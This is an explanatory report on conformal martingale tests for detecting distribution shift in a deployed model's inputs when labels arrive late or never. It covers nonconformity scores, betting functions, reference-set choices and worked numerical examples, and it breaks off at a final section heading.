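# Conformal tests for change in a stream of inputs when labels arrive late or never

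## What does a conformal martingale test, and what changes when labels are missing?

A conformal martingale is a running statistical test of whether a stream of data still looks the way it did before. It comes from conformal prediction, a branch of machine learning that evaluates a new observation by ranking it against others, and it assumes nothing about the shape of the data's distribution. Its main use is to monitor a prediction model after deployment, because the model may need retraining when the data change. The test limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm to a maximum that the user chooses in advance.

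Sepsis prediction is a typical case. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that uses a patient's electronic record (vital signs, laboratory tests, medical history, demographics) to predict the risk of sepsis, a life-threatening infection. The record is the input, X, and whether the patient develops sepsis is the label, Y. The hospital has X at the moment of prediction but must wait for Y until the illness has run its course or a clinician has reviewed the chart. If the patient moves elsewhere, the hospital may never learn Y. A lender usually waits longer, since a default comes months or years after the application.

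Once such a model is in service, the hospital might begin to admit more young adults, whom the training data cover well and whose risk is low and easy to predict. It might instead admit patients much older than those in the training data. Or a new microbial strain might appear that is especially severe in children, so that a record that used to indicate low risk now indicates high risk. Prinster and colleagues regard the first change as benign and the other two as harmful. The hospital would like to learn of a harmful change quickly, and its ability to do so depends a good deal on whether it has the labels.

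### Exchangeability and the ways it can fail

A conformal martingale tests the hypothesis that a sequence of observations is exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of it is equally probable. Independent draws from one fixed distribution are exchangeable, but a finite exchangeable sequence need not consist of independent draws. A shuffled dataset, for example, is exchangeable, but its members are not independent draws because each one that appears cannot appear again. For infinite sequences the difference almost vanishes. Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021) explain in *Retrain or not retrain* that, by a theorem of de Finetti, every infinite exchangeable sequence is a mixture of independent draws from fixed distributions, under a weak technical condition. Shuffling also provides a control experiment, because a martingale that grows on the original data should not grow on a shuffled copy.

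Exchangeability can fail even when a hospital would say nothing has changed. If the same patient contributes five records in a row, or if night admissions differ from day admissions, the order of the records is informative, so they are not exchangeable from the start. *Testing for concept shift online* (Vovk, 2020) gives the example of handwritten letters in an English text, where "u" almost always follows "q". An alarm therefore means that the order matters, but not necessarily that a new distribution has replaced an old one.

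Splitting the joint distribution of inputs and labels into P(X) and P(Y given X) helps distinguish the ways a new distribution can differ from the old one. Under covariate shift, P(X) changes and P(Y given X) stays the same. For example, the hospital's patients get younger or older, but a patient with a given record runs the same risk as before. Under concept shift, P(Y given X) changes, as with the new strain. The joint distribution also splits into P(Y) and P(X given Y). Under label shift, P(Y) changes and P(X given Y) stays the same. For example, an outbreak might double the number of sepsis cases without changing what septic patients' records look like. Label shift usually alters P(X) too, because the inputs are a mixture of septic and non-septic records whose proportions have changed.

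The names vary between papers. In this report, concept shift always means a change in P(Y given X), but Vovk's note on concept shift uses the term for a change in P(X given Y). In his example of diagnosing cold, flu and Covid-19 from symptoms, a new variant that brings new symptoms is a concept shift, and a change in the prevalence of each disease is a label shift.

Volkhonskiy, Burnaev and colleagues (2017) point out in *Inductive Conformal Martingales for Change-Point Detection* that the test cannot detect a change that happened before the first observation, because all the observations then come from the new distribution. The test only compares parts of the stream with each other, so to compare the hospital's current patients with those of the training period, an engineer has to put some records from that period at the start of the stream, as Vovk, Petej and colleagues do in their experiments.

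### From strange observations to p-values

The observations tested for exchangeability may be whole patient records, images or pairs of inputs and labels, which have no natural ranking. The first step is therefore to reduce each observation to a number, its nonconformity score, which is large if the observation is strange. Almost any learning algorithm can supply one. When labels are available, a common choice is the absolute difference between the model's prediction and the true label. Without labels, the score might be the distance from the new input to its nearest neighbour in a training set. The only formal requirement is that an observation's score may depend on the other observations but not on the order in which they arrived.

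The conformal p-value then ranks the newest score among all scores so far. Let s₁, …, sₙ be the scores of the first n observations, the new one included, and let θₙ be a random number that the computer draws uniformly from [0,1]. Then

pₙ = ( #{i : sᵢ > sₙ} + θₙ · #{i : sᵢ = sₙ} ) / n

where # stands for "the number of". The second term breaks ties at random, and since the new score always ties with itself, this term is never empty. Suppose that n = 20 and the new score is the largest. No score exceeds it and one equals it, so p₂₀ = θ₂₀/20, a number between 0 and 0.05. If the new score is the smallest and has no ties, p₂₀ lies between 0.95 and 1. A small p-value means a strange observation.

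This convention varies between papers, so it is worth checking in each one. Vovk, Petej and colleagues count the scores below the new one, but their scores measure how typical an observation is, so a small p-value still means strangeness. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026), in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*, also count the values below the new one, but those values can be the observations themselves or any score of them. With their formula, a strangeness score higher than all earlier ones gives a p-value near 1. Replacing p with 1 − p converts one convention to the other.

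If the observations are exchangeable, the p-values p₁, p₂, … are independent and uniform on [0,1] for any data distribution and any score. To see why, suppose we know the first n observations but not their order. Under exchangeability, each is equally likely to have come last, so the newest score is equally likely to take any rank from 1 to n. The random number θₙ spreads each rank evenly over an interval of length 1/n, which makes pₙ uniform. Because the scores ignore order, the later p-values depend on the first n observations only as an unordered collection. Knowing that collection and all later observations still leaves pₙ uniform, so pₙ is independent of all later p-values. This holds for every n, so all the p-values are independent of each other. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) calls a closely related fact, that the errors of online conformal prediction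 are independent, a "surprising and deep result". One would expect the comparisons to be dependent, because each observation takes part in every later one.

### Betting against uniformity

The test now has a simpler job, which is to notice when a sequence of numbers between 0 and 1 stops being independent and uniform. It does this by betting. An imaginary player starts with a capital of 1. Before each p-value appears she chooses a betting function f, a nonnegative function on [0,1] whose integral is 1, and when the p-value p arrives her capital is multiplied by f(p). After n steps she has

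Mₙ = f₁(p₁) · f₂(p₂) · … · fₙ(pₙ)

and this capital process is the conformal martingale. The requirement that f integrates to 1 makes the game fair. If pₙ is uniform and independent of the past, the expected value of fₙ(pₙ) is exactly that integral, so the expected capital after the next bet equals the capital before it. The player cannot go into debt, and if nothing has changed she has no strategy that makes money on average. A large capital is therefore evidence that something is wrong with the hypothesis.

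By Ville's inequality (1939), the chance that the capital ever reaches 1/α is at most α under exchangeability. Suppose the player stops as soon as she has 1/α. The game is fair and her capital is never negative, so her expected capital when she stops is at most the 1 she started with. If she reaches 1/α with probability q, her expected capital is at least q/α, so q is at most α. With α = 0.01, the alarm threshold is 100, and the chance of a false alarm is at most 1% over the whole stream, however often anyone looks. By contrast, someone who ran a fresh, independent ordinary test at the 1% level every day would have a 63% chance of at least one false alarm within a hundred days.

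Take the bet f(p) = 2 − 2p, which pays when p-values are small. Its integral over [0,1] is 1, as it must be. A p-value of 0.05 multiplies the capital by 1.9, and a p-value of 0.9 multiplies it by 0.2. Now suppose that eight p-values of 0.05 arrive in a row:

| p-values of 0.05 so far | Capital |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 3.6 |
| 4 | 13 |
| 6 | 47 |
| 7 | 89 |
| 8 | 170 |

The eighth p-value takes the capital past 100 and raises the alarm. If a single p-value of 0.9 had come first, the capital would have been 34 after the same eight, and raising the alarm would have taken two more like them. This bet at most doubles the capital each time, so no sequence could raise the alarm before the seventh observation.

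Under exchangeability, the chance that eight p-values in a row fall at or below 0.05 is about 4 in 100 billion. The capital of 170 is modest for such an unlikely run because the player fixed a cautious bet before she saw any data. Her capital also tends to shrink while nothing changes. The average multiplier is 1, but a few lucky streaks raise that average, and the typical multiplier (the geometric mean) is about 0.74. After twenty ordinary observations, her capital would typically be near 0.002, and she would then need seventeen p-values of 0.05, rather than eight, to reach 100.

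The best bet depends on how the p-values are distributed after the change. Vovk (2020), in *Testing randomness*, a review of the field, explains that a player who knows their true density should use it as her betting function, because it maximises the expected growth of the logarithm of her capital. If the density after the change were 2 − 2p, the bet in the example would typically multiply the capital by about 1.21 per observation, and a player who began with 1 would need roughly 24 observations to reach 100. In practice nobody knows the density, but a player can estimate it from the p-values so far or spread her capital over several bets.

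Her bet at step n may depend on the earlier p-values but not on the raw observations behind them. Statisticians call the information available at each step a filtration. A conformal martingale is fair in the filtration of p-values, which contains less information than the raw observations. Suppose the first patient has an exceptionally high score. The second will then probably have a lower one, and by the formula p₂ will be above 0.5. A player who had seen the first score could bet on that and win even without a shift. Vovk notes in his review that in the filtration of the raw observations, only constant processes are fair under every exchangeable distribution, and a constant process cannot be used as a test.

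His review also applies the method to the USPS dataset, 9,298 images of handwritten digits known to be non-exchangeable. For each image, the score compared the distance to the nearest image with the same label and the distance to the nearest image with a different label. The capital rose from 1 to 4.71 × 10¹⁸, but on a randomly shuffled copy of the dataset the same martingale finished at 0.0142. Shuffling changes only the order of the labelled images, so the order must account for the growth.

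### A test of the scores

Strictly speaking, a conformal martingale tests whether the p-values from one particular score are independent and uniform. Exchangeability implies that they are, but the converse is false. The martingale cannot detect a change that leaves the distribution of that score the same.

Szabadváry (2026), in *Conformal Blindness*, constructed a case in which the test completely misses a large change. His inputs and labels were pairs of normal variables with correlation 1/2, and his score was the true density of the label given the input, which is ideal for prediction. In one simulation, the means moved from (0, 0) to (2, 2) after 10,000 observations, and the capital rose above 10²⁵⁵ over the next 10,000. In the other, the means moved to (20, 10), far enough that the old and new data formed two separate clusters, but the capital kept falling. This larger move changed the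 label's mean by exactly the amount predicted from the change in the input, so P(Y given X) and the distribution of the scores stayed the same. The p-values therefore remained uniform, and no betting function could have detected the change.

The score in that experiment used the labels and missed a covariate shift. Szabadváry remarks that this failure is less bad than it looks, because prediction sets built on the same score stay valid after such a shift and get no wider. That reassurance does not extend to a score that uses only inputs, which cannot detect a change in P(Y given X) that leaves P(X) the same, even though such a change can make the predictions wrong.

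### The method since 2003

*Testing Exchangeability On-Line* (Vovk, Nouretdinov and Gammerman, 2003) introduced the method, with bets that paid off when p-values were abnormally small. *Plug-in martingales for testing exchangeability on-line* (Fedorova, Gammerman and colleagues, 2012) extended the bets to any departure from uniformity by estimating the density of past p-values, so p-values that cluster around 0.5 or near 1 also count as evidence. Volkhonskiy and colleagues computed the scores from a fixed training set, which avoids recalculating every score whenever an observation arrives. The method was in industrial use by 2020, and Vovk's review mentions a Microsoft Azure module that applies it to anomalies in time series.

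Until recently, most of this work proved that false alarms are rare but studied the speed of detection only in simulations. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas analyze the speed theoretically and find that, with the standard martingale, the delay before an alarm can grow in proportion to the time that passed before the change. This is essentially because of the loss of capital that the example above shows on a small scale. Their own method restarts the betting at every time step and divides the capital among the restarts. Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026), in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, address the same problem with a fixed reference set and a restarting strategy borrowed from portfolio selection. *Betting on Moments* (2026) widens the choice of bets from straight lines such as 2 − 2p to polynomials that respond to changes in the spread or skewness of the p-values.

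However, the guarantee depends on the scores being exchangeable. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) examines a setting where this might not hold, because the model that produces the scores keeps adapting after deployment. If the model's updates change the scores, the scores may not be exchangeable even though the incoming data are.

### Labels at once, late or never

If each label arrives before the next input, the hospital can score each patient's input and label together, using the difference between prediction and outcome. The martingale then tests whether these pairs are exchangeable. Such a score responds to changes that affect the model's errors, which are usually the changes that matter. Vovk, Petej and colleagues observe that if the model is robust to a moderate covariate shift, a test on its errors will not raise an alarm. They think this is right, since the model does not need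 retraining.

When labels arrive late, the p-value of a pair can't be computed until the label arrives, but the p-value of the input can. The hospital can still run a martingale on completed pairs, but the label lag, the time between an input and its label, adds to the time the betting takes to detect a change. The test can also lose its guarantee if the lag is related to the outcome. For example, a lender learns of an early default within months but can confirm a full repayment only at the end of the loan. If the lender processes outcomes in the order they arrive, defaults come first and repayments last, so the sequence is not exchangeable even if borrowers have not changed.

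Without labels, the martingale can test only the inputs. The guarantee against false alarms still holds, because if the input-label pairs are exchangeable, so are the inputs on their own. An input-only martingale therefore reaches 100 with probability at most 1% under exchangeability. But we can't tell from flat capital whether the hospital is stable or a new strain is making children much sicker while the records of those who come in look the same as before.

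Prinster and colleagues simulated this contrast, with age as the only input and results averaged over 20 random seeds. They ran an input-only martingale beside another that used the labels and could adjust for mild covariate shift. When the patients became somewhat younger, the input-only martingale triggered the adjustment and the label-based one raised no alarm. When the patients became much older, the adjustment failed and the label-based martingale raised an alarm. When P(Y given X) changed but the ages did not, the label-based martingale raised an alarm and the input-only one detected no shift in age. That combination let the researchers diagnose a concept shift. A hospital still waiting for its labels could have run only the input-only martingale, so it would have received no alarm about the concept shift.

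## How is the test built from inputs alone?

While the hospital waits for labels, it can test the records themselves. It first splits its existing records into two parts. It trains the scoring method on one part, then shuffles the other and puts it at the start of the stream as the first reference set. The computer then goes through five steps for each new patient.

1. **Embed the input.** An encoder φ, usually a neural network, turns the record x into a shorter list of numbers z = φ(x), its embedding. A record with only a few measurements can skip this step.
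2. **Score it.** A function A turns z into a single number s = A(z), the nonconformity score. The label plays no part in it.
3. **Rank it.** The computer compares s with the scores in the reference set and calculates its conformal p-value.
4. **Bet.** The player has already chosen her betting function f, and her capital is multiplied by f(p). *Betting on Moments* recommends adding up logarithms instead, because a long product can become too large or too small for a computer to store.
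5. **Compare the capital with the threshold.** If it has reached 1/α, the alarm goes off. Otherwise the record joins the reference set and the player chooses her next bet.

The first step, encoding the input, matters most for images and other inputs with thousands of values. *Backward Conformal Prediction under Covariate Shift* (2026) describes the trade-off in a related task, estimating how much more common each input has become. Using the full input introduces no bias, but the estimate is hard to make in high dimensions. The model's last internal layer and its sorted output scores both have fewer dimensions, but using them can bias the estimate. A martingale does not need this estimate, but using one involves a similar compromise, because no later step can recover a change that the encoder has removed.

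An encoder can even be trained to remove a change from its features. *Deceptive Risk Minimization* (Majumdar, 2025) considers a robot that learns from demonstrations during which the table changes colour. A martingale on the raw images rises sharply after the colour changes, and so does one on the features of an ordinarily trained model. Majumdar then adds the martingale's capital to the training loss, which pushes the encoder towards features on which the capital stays low. The aim is a robot that works on a table of any colour. But a monitor that used those features would raise no alarm when the table changed, so an engineer who reuses the deployed model's embedding should check which changes it was trained to ignore.

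### What different scores respond to

**Nearest-neighbour distance** is the average distance from the new embedding to its k nearest neighbours in some collection of earlier ones:

s(x) = (1/k) · [ d(z, z₍₁₎) + … + d(z, z₍ₖ₎) ]

Volkhonskiy and colleagues use k = 7, while Majumdar uses k = 1 and takes d to be the cosine distance, 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. The score rises when patients come from a sparse region of the training data, such as an age group with few patients. If the hospital admits more of its most typical patients, the score falls and the p-values move towards 1, so only a bet on large p-values will profit.

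In high dimensions, distances become nearly equal. Suppose a record has 10,000 independent measurements, each standard normal. The squared distance between two such records averages 20,000, with a standard deviation of 283. Shifting one measurement by three standard deviations adds about 9, which is far too little to notice in a single record. Storage is also a problem. In *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, Cai and Koutsoukos (2020) monitor camera images in a driving simulator and reject this distance score because the car would have to store its whole training set.

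**Density scores** use an estimate f̂ of how the inputs were distributed before the change, usually as s(x) = −log f̂(x), so inputs that used to be improbable score high. Cai and Koutsoukos object that the usual kernel estimate requires estimating a density in a high-dimensional space. Even a perfect estimate can mislead in high dimensions. If each record contains 10,000 standard normal measurements, a record with every value exactly average has the highest density and the lowest strangeness score, yet practically no real record looks like that.

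If the engineer has some idea of the coming change, a likelihood ratio is more sensitive. Volkhonskiy and colleagues divide the density expected after the change by the density estimated before it:

s(x) = f̂₁(x) / f̂₀(x)

They average f₁ over a range of possible parameters rather than assume it is known exactly. In one of their simulations, the mean of a normal variable moved from 0 to 1 after 100 observations. With the false-alarm probability at 5% for both scores, the average delay was 14 observations with the likelihood ratio and 34 with nearest neighbours. The likelihood ratio's advantage depends on having guessed the kind of change roughly right.

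**Reconstruction error** comes from an autoencoder, a network that compresses an input and then rebuilds it. If x̂ is the rebuilt version, the score is the squared difference:

s(x) = ‖x − x̂‖²

*Detecting Adversarial Examples in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems using Variational Autoencoder for Regression* (2020) describes a martingale built on this score. The martingale responds to inputs with structure that the autoencoder has not learned to reproduce, and it can handle images because the network's parameters replace the stored training set. Its weakness is that the network is trained to reconstruct inputs, not to detect strange ones. Cai and Koutsoukos note that the method assumes familiar inputs will be easier to reconstruct, but a plain grey image might be easy to reconstruct even if the training set contained nothing like it.

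Cai and Koutsoukos also draw several reconstructions of each image and compute a p-value for each reconstruction. This makes the detector less sensitive to one unlucky draw, but p-values from the same image are not independent. A rare but legitimate image can make all of them small at once, so Ville's inequality does not bound the probability of a false alarm for a martingale that multiplies bets on them.

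**One-class distance** comes from a network trained for the detection task itself. The version that Cai and Koutsoukos use, deep support vector data description, learns a map φ that sends the n training inputs close to a fixed centre c by minimising

(1/n) · Σ ‖φ(xᵢ) − c‖² + (λ/2) · Σ ‖Wₗ‖²

where the Wₗ are the network's weight matrices and λ controls a penalty on large weights. The score is then the distance from φ(x) to c. The obvious danger is that the network could send every possible input to c, which would make the score useless. To prevent this, the designers leave out bias terms and bounded activation functions, and set c to the average output of the untrained network on some training data. A milder form of the problem can remain, since a change along a direction that the network has flattened barely affects the score.

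Older detectors also produce scores of this kind. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach, 2026) mentions the isolation forest, which measures how few random cuts separate a record from the rest, and the one-class support vector machine, which measures a record's distance to a boundary around the normal data.

**The deployed model's own uncertainty** is the cheapest score, because the model has already computed it. If the model gives class k the probability πₖ(x), the entropy of its prediction is

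s(x) = −Σ πₖ(x) · log πₖ(x)

The score can be the entropy of the model's predicted probabilities, or one minus the largest of them. *Testing For Distribution Shifts with Conditional Conformal Test Martingales* (Shaer, Bar and colleagues, 2026) uses the entropy of an image classifier to detect blur, noise and other corruptions. Entropy needs no label because it depends only on what the model predicts. It changes when inputs become more or less ambiguous to the model, and it reduces an image of any size to one number. But it fails if the model is as confident about unfamiliar inputs as about familiar ones. It also cannot distinguish a sepsis risk of 2% from one of 98%, which both have an entropy of 0.098, so the predicted risks could reverse without changing the score.

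A hospital that can't decide between three scores can run a separate martingale on each. If it raises each threshold from 100 to 300, the chance of any false alarm is still at most 1%.

### Which scores keep the guarantee

Any of these scores is safe to use if the hospital either fixes it in advance, using records that never enter the stream, or recomputes it at every step for all the pooled records (the reference set and the new one), by a rule that ignores their order. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) explains that, for a score based on a fitted model, the second condition, known as symmetry, means that permuting the training data must leave the fitted model unchanged. *Feedback-Enhanced Online Multiple Testing with Applications to Conformal Selection* (2025) proves that such a score may even change as data accumulate while the p-values remain valid and independent.

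A single p-value does not strictly require a symmetric score. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) points out that exchangeable data are enough if one compares the observed statistic with its value under every possible ordering. With 20 observations there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orderings, whereas a symmetric score requires only 20 numbers. The proof that a martingale's p-values are independent also relies on symmetry.

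The easiest way to break the guarantee is to train the score on records that stay in the reference set. Suppose the score is the distance to the nearest of 100 training records, and the reference set is the same 100 records. Each reference record scores 0 because its nearest training record is itself. The next patient is at a positive distance from all of them, so her p-value is below 0.01 even though nothing has changed. An autoencoder has a weaker form of the same problem, because it usually reconstructs its training inputs better than new ones.

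Some software breaks the condition less visibly. Hennhöfer and colleagues warn that several detectors in PyOD, a popular Python library, do not apply a fixed function after training. They name COPOD, ECOD, LOCI, SOS and COF, and say that p-values based on these detectors are not valid.

Both conditions assume that the reference set grows with the stream. If it stays fixed, successive p-values become dependent, and Shaer and colleagues find that an uncorrected martingale then raises too many false alarms.

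#### Updating the encoder in mid-stream

Suppose an engineer replaces the encoder after 1,000 patients and keeps the old scores. The old scores were spread evenly between 0 and 1, but the new encoder stretches distances, so scores are now spread evenly between 0 and 2. About half of the next patients will score higher than everyone before the update. The capital will soon pass 100, even though the patient population has not changed.

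One fix is to keep the raw records and rescore all of them with the new encoder, which works if the engineer trained that encoder on separate data. If she trained it on part of the reference set, those records will tend to look less strange than the new ones, which is the same problem that arose with the 100 training records.

She could instead start an empty reference set at the moment of the update. The new encoder may then learn from every earlier record, because under exchangeability the later records are still exchangeable among themselves, whatever the earlier ones were. The player can also keep her capital. But the test can no longer detect a change that happened before the update.

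Neither repair suits a model that updates after every patient. For such a model, the simplest solution is to keep a frozen copy of the encoder and use it only for monitoring.

### A cluster that hides itself

A score can satisfy the symmetry condition and still detect change poorly. Suppose each record is a single number, the reference set contains 1.0, 1.2, 1.5 and 1.9, and the score is the distance to the nearest other point in the pool. A new record of 4.0 has a score of 2.1, the largest of the five, so its p-value is at most 1/5 = 0.2. The next record is 4.1.

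| Record | Distance within the pool, before 4.1 | Distance within the pool, after 4.1 | Distance to a separate training set (1.1 and 1.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 1.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 4.0 | 2.1 | 0.1 | 2.4 |
| 4.1 | – | 0.1 | 2.5 |

The two new records are now each other's nearest neighbours and have the lowest scores in the pool, so the second unusual patient looks more ordinary than any of the original four. Four scores are higher than the score for 4.1, and two are equal to it (its own and the one for 4.0), so its p-value is (4 + 2θ)/6, which is at least 0.67.

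Averaging over more neighbours only postpones this. With k = 2, the record of 4.1 is still the strangest, because its second neighbour is 2.2 away. But if 4.2 arrives next, it has two close neighbours, and its p-value is at least 0.57. A bet on large p-values might profit while the new records lie closer together than the old ones. Once the new records are spaced like the old ones, the p-values give little sign of a change. The same can happen with a density estimate or an autoencoder that is refitted to the whole pool, since the new records score as less strange after each refit.

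Measuring the distance to a separate training set avoids the problem. If that set consists of 1.1 and 1.6, the scores of 4.0 and 4.1 are 2.4 and 2.5, whatever else arrives. The p-value of 4.1 is then at most 1/6, or 0.17. The new records still join the reference set and gradually make later ones rank as less extreme, but they cannot lower each other's scores. This is a good reason to prefer a score fixed on separate data for detecting a lasting change, even where a symmetric score would be equally valid.

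### Fitting the bet to the score

The player also has to bet on the right kind of departure from uniformity. One of the oldest bets is the power bet, f(p) = εp^(ε−1) with ε between 0 and 1. With ε = 1/2, a p-value of 0.01 multiplies the capital by 5, a p-value of 0.25 leaves it the same, and a p-value of 1 halves it. As Cai and Koutsoukos point out, the capital grows only if many p-values are small.

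The choice of ranking formula matters for this bet. Cai and Koutsoukos leave the new score out of the count, so an input stranger than the whole reference set has a p-value of 0, and the power bet would make the capital infinite. Hennhöfer and colleagues avoid this by adding 1 to both the numerator and the denominator. But their p-values are slightly too large on average, which would give a small unfair advantage to a player who bets on large p-values. Breaking ties at random avoids both problems.

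The linear bet can pay in either direction:

f(p) = 1 + ε(2p − 1), with ε between −1 and 1

The player wins money on small p-values if ε is negative and on large ones if it is positive. The bet 2 − 2p is the case ε = −1. She can gain on average only if the mean p-value differs from 0.5, and she has to guess whether it will be above or below. Shaer and colleagues use an algorithm to adjust ε after each p-value.

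The Simple Jumper bets with several values of ε at once. It divides the capital equally among five accounts, which use ε = −1/2, −1/4, 0, 1/4 and 1/2. Before each observation, every account pays a small fraction J of its money (1% in most of Szabadváry's experiments) into a common pot, which is then shared out equally. Each account then bets, and the martingale is the total money in the five accounts. If p-values become small, the accounts with negative ε grow and soon hold most of the money. If large p-values follow later, the other accounts still have money to bet because of the sharing.

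#### Changes that cancel

None of the jumper's five accounts can profit on average if the mean p-value stays at 0.5. Suppose the score is the raw value x of a blood measurement that used to follow N(0,1), a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and now follows N(0,4). High readings produce p-values near 0 and low readings produce p-values near 1. These balance exactly, so the mean p-value is still 0.5 although the readings are twice as spread out. However, the average of |2p − 1| rises from 0.5 to about 0.70 with a large reference set from before the change, because this quantity measures how far p-values lie from 0.5.

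The simplest fix is to change the score to |x|. Readings far from zero in either direction then count as strange, the mean p-value falls to about 0.30, and a linear bet can profit. For a score such as entropy, which has no natural zero, an engineer could use its distance from its median in a separate dataset.

The other remedy is to keep the score and change the bet. The Legendre jumper in *Betting on Moments* replaces 2p − 1 with a polynomial of higher degree from the same orthogonal family. The bet of degree 2 is

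f(p) = 1 + ε(6p² − 6p + 1)

The polynomial equals 1 at both ends of the interval and −1/2 in the middle, and its integral is 0, so the bet is fair. A positive ε increases the capital when p-values cluster near the ends, and a negative ε does so when they cluster in the middle. Szabadváry tested this bet on p-values from a beta(0.3, 0.3) distribution, which has a mean of 1/2 but puts most of its weight near 0 and 1. The linear jumper lost capital, while the degree-2 jumper's capital grew exponentially.

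The next table compares the remedies when the standard deviation of the measurement doubles, as in the example, and when it halves. It gives the geometric mean of the factor by which one observation multiplies the capital, assuming a large reference set from before the change. The linear and degree-2 bets use ε = 1/2 or −1/2, whichever does better.

| Score and bet | Spread doubles | Spread halves |
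|---|---|---|
| x, linear | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| \|x\|, linear | 1.16 | 1.19 |
| x, degree 2 | 1.16 | 1.15 |
| x, power with ε = 1/2 | 1.26 | 0.74 |

When the spread doubles, either changing the score or changing the bet raises the capital from 1 to 100 in a little over 30 observations. The power bet is even faster, because a very small p-value multiplies the capital many times, while a large one can at most halve it. It is this fast only if the reference set is large enough to produce very small p-values, and it loses capital quickly when the spread halves.

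Each remedy works less well when the change is of another kind. If the measurement's mean moves from 0 to 1 while its variance stays at 1, the mean p-value falls to 0.24 with x as the score but only to 0.36 with |x|. Degree 2 alone also works badly when the change is mainly in the mean p-value. Szabadváry ran the jumpers on wine data that switched from red to white, with a score that used the quality labels. The final capital was about 10³⁹ with degree 1 and 10¹⁰ with degree 2.

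Multiplying the two bets together gave a final capital of about 10⁵², more than either bet alone. The product of a degree-1 and a degree-2 bet still integrates to 1, so the combination is fair, but it needs an account for each of the 25 pairs of ε values. With four degrees there are 625 accounts, and the best one receives only 1/625 of the common pot, which slows the response to a change. Szabadváry's version uses fewer accounts. It runs a separate jumper for each degree, takes the capital-weighted average ε in each, and bets on the product. With three degrees it needs 15 accounts instead of 125, and on the same wines it finished at about 10⁴⁹, compared with 10⁵¹ for the full version.

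## Which earlier inputs should a new input be compared with?

The hospital can let the reference set grow with the stream, as the standard martingale does, or use only the records it held before monitoring began. If the set grows, unusual records join it and make later ones rank as less extreme, so a change gradually becomes harder to detect. This happens even when the score is fixed on separate data. Keeping the reference set fixed avoids the problem, but the proof that false alarms are rare then no longer holds. In 2026 two groups repaired that proof in different ways.

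### Starting with no earlier data

In a cold start, monitoring begins with no earlier records. A martingale then cannot detect a change that happened before monitoring began, whatever the score or bet.

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, demonstrated this with two simulated classes. The shift raised one class's share of the data from 25% to 75% and reduced the classifier's accuracy by more than 10%. In 50 runs that began after the shift (a cold start), the martingales did not grow. In another 50 runs, the first 100 observations came from the training distribution. This warm start helped, but only a small fraction of the martingales raised an alarm. The score in these runs used the labels, but a cold start has the same effect on a test of inputs.

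Podkopaev and Ramdas also tested gradual drifts. The martingales consistently detected a drift that raised the share of the class by 20 percentage points every 150 observations, but had much less power when the share rose by 5 points every 75. The faster drift was also more than twice as large in total, so speed may not explain all of the difference in power. Podkopaev and Ramdas add that the capital may start to fall some time after a shift, as the shifted distribution becomes the "new normal".

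### How a growing set absorbs a change

The effect is easiest to calculate when every score after the change is higher than every score before it. Suppose that T observations came before the change, and take the k-th one after it. Only other post-change scores can exceed the new score. These k scores are exchangeable among themselves, so the number that exceed the newest is equally likely to be 0, 1, …, k − 1. Adding the random tie-breaker spreads the total evenly over [0, k]. There are T + k scores in the pool, so the p-value is uniform on

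[0, k/(T + k)]

and its mean is half the upper limit. With T = 100, the mean is 0.005 for the first observation after the change, 0.045 for the tenth and 0.25 for the hundredth. By the thousandth it is 0.45, although the new scores are as far from the old ones as they ever were.

Usually the old and new scores overlap. Let m be the probability that an old score exceeds a new one, which is 1/2 if nothing has changed. The mean p-value of the k-th observation then differs from 1/2 by

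(1/2 − m) · T/(T + k)

so the difference has halved by the time the set holds as many new observations as old ones. In an illustration by Shaer and colleagues, 100 reference scores and 300 ordinary observations came before 2,000 whose mean had moved by one standard deviation. By this formula, the mean p-value is 0.24 just after the change and 0.46 at the end. The running average that they plotted drifts back towards 0.5 in the same way.

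For a small change, the total evidence is limited even if the stream never ends. At each step, a player who always makes the best linear bet increases the logarithm of her capital by roughly six times the square of the difference between the mean p-value and 1/2. These gains add up to about 6T(1/2 − m)², where T is the number of observations before the change and m is the mean p-value just after it. If the scores rise by a fifth of a standard deviation after 100 observations, m is 0.44 and the sum is about 1.9. Her capital would typically grow from 1 to about 7 and then stop growing, however many more patients arrived.

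Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove an impossibility theorem for the same situation, in which the change happens at a fixed time and the stream continues until the observations from before the change are a negligible part of it. They therefore study detection speed only for changes that come later and later.

Dilution is mainly a problem when the change comes early in the stream. After 10,000 ordinary patients, the first hundred unusual ones reduce the difference between later unusual patients and the comparison set by only 1%. A growing comparison set also keeps the p-values independent, so the test needs no correction for sampling error.

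### Why freezing the set breaks the guarantee

Freezing the reference set, so that no new records are added, makes successive p-values dependent. Suppose the set is frozen at four scores, and each of the first three new patients scores higher than all four. If the p-values were independent, the probability of this would be 1/5 for each patient, or 1/125 for all three. Under exchangeability the probability is 1/35, because this happens whenever the new patients have the three highest of the seven scores.

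A player who had bet everything on the lowest fifth of the p-values would now have a capital of 125. Her chance of a false alarm at a threshold of 100 is therefore at least 2.9%, although the guarantee was supposed to limit it to 1% over the whole stream.

The cause is sampling error. If four reference scores all happen to be low, most new patients will look strange. Each p-value is still uniform on its own, because the errors average out over possible reference sets. But the hospital compares every patient with the same set, so the same error affects every p-value, and a player who learns from past p-values can detect it and bet on it.

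A larger reference set reduces the error but doesn't remove it. With n reference scores, the long-run mean of the p-values typically differs from 1/2 by about 1/√(12n), or 0.029 for n = 100. The best linear bet on that error adds about 1/(2n) per observation to the logarithm of the capital. Even though nothing has changed, the capital then grows from 1 to 100 in about 920 patients with 100 reference scores, and in about 9,200 patients with 1,000. The error is almost never exactly zero, so a player who keeps learning is nearly certain to raise a false alarm eventually. Shaer and colleagues found that the uncorrected test raised false alarms too often even with large reference sets.

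### Charging the player for sampling error

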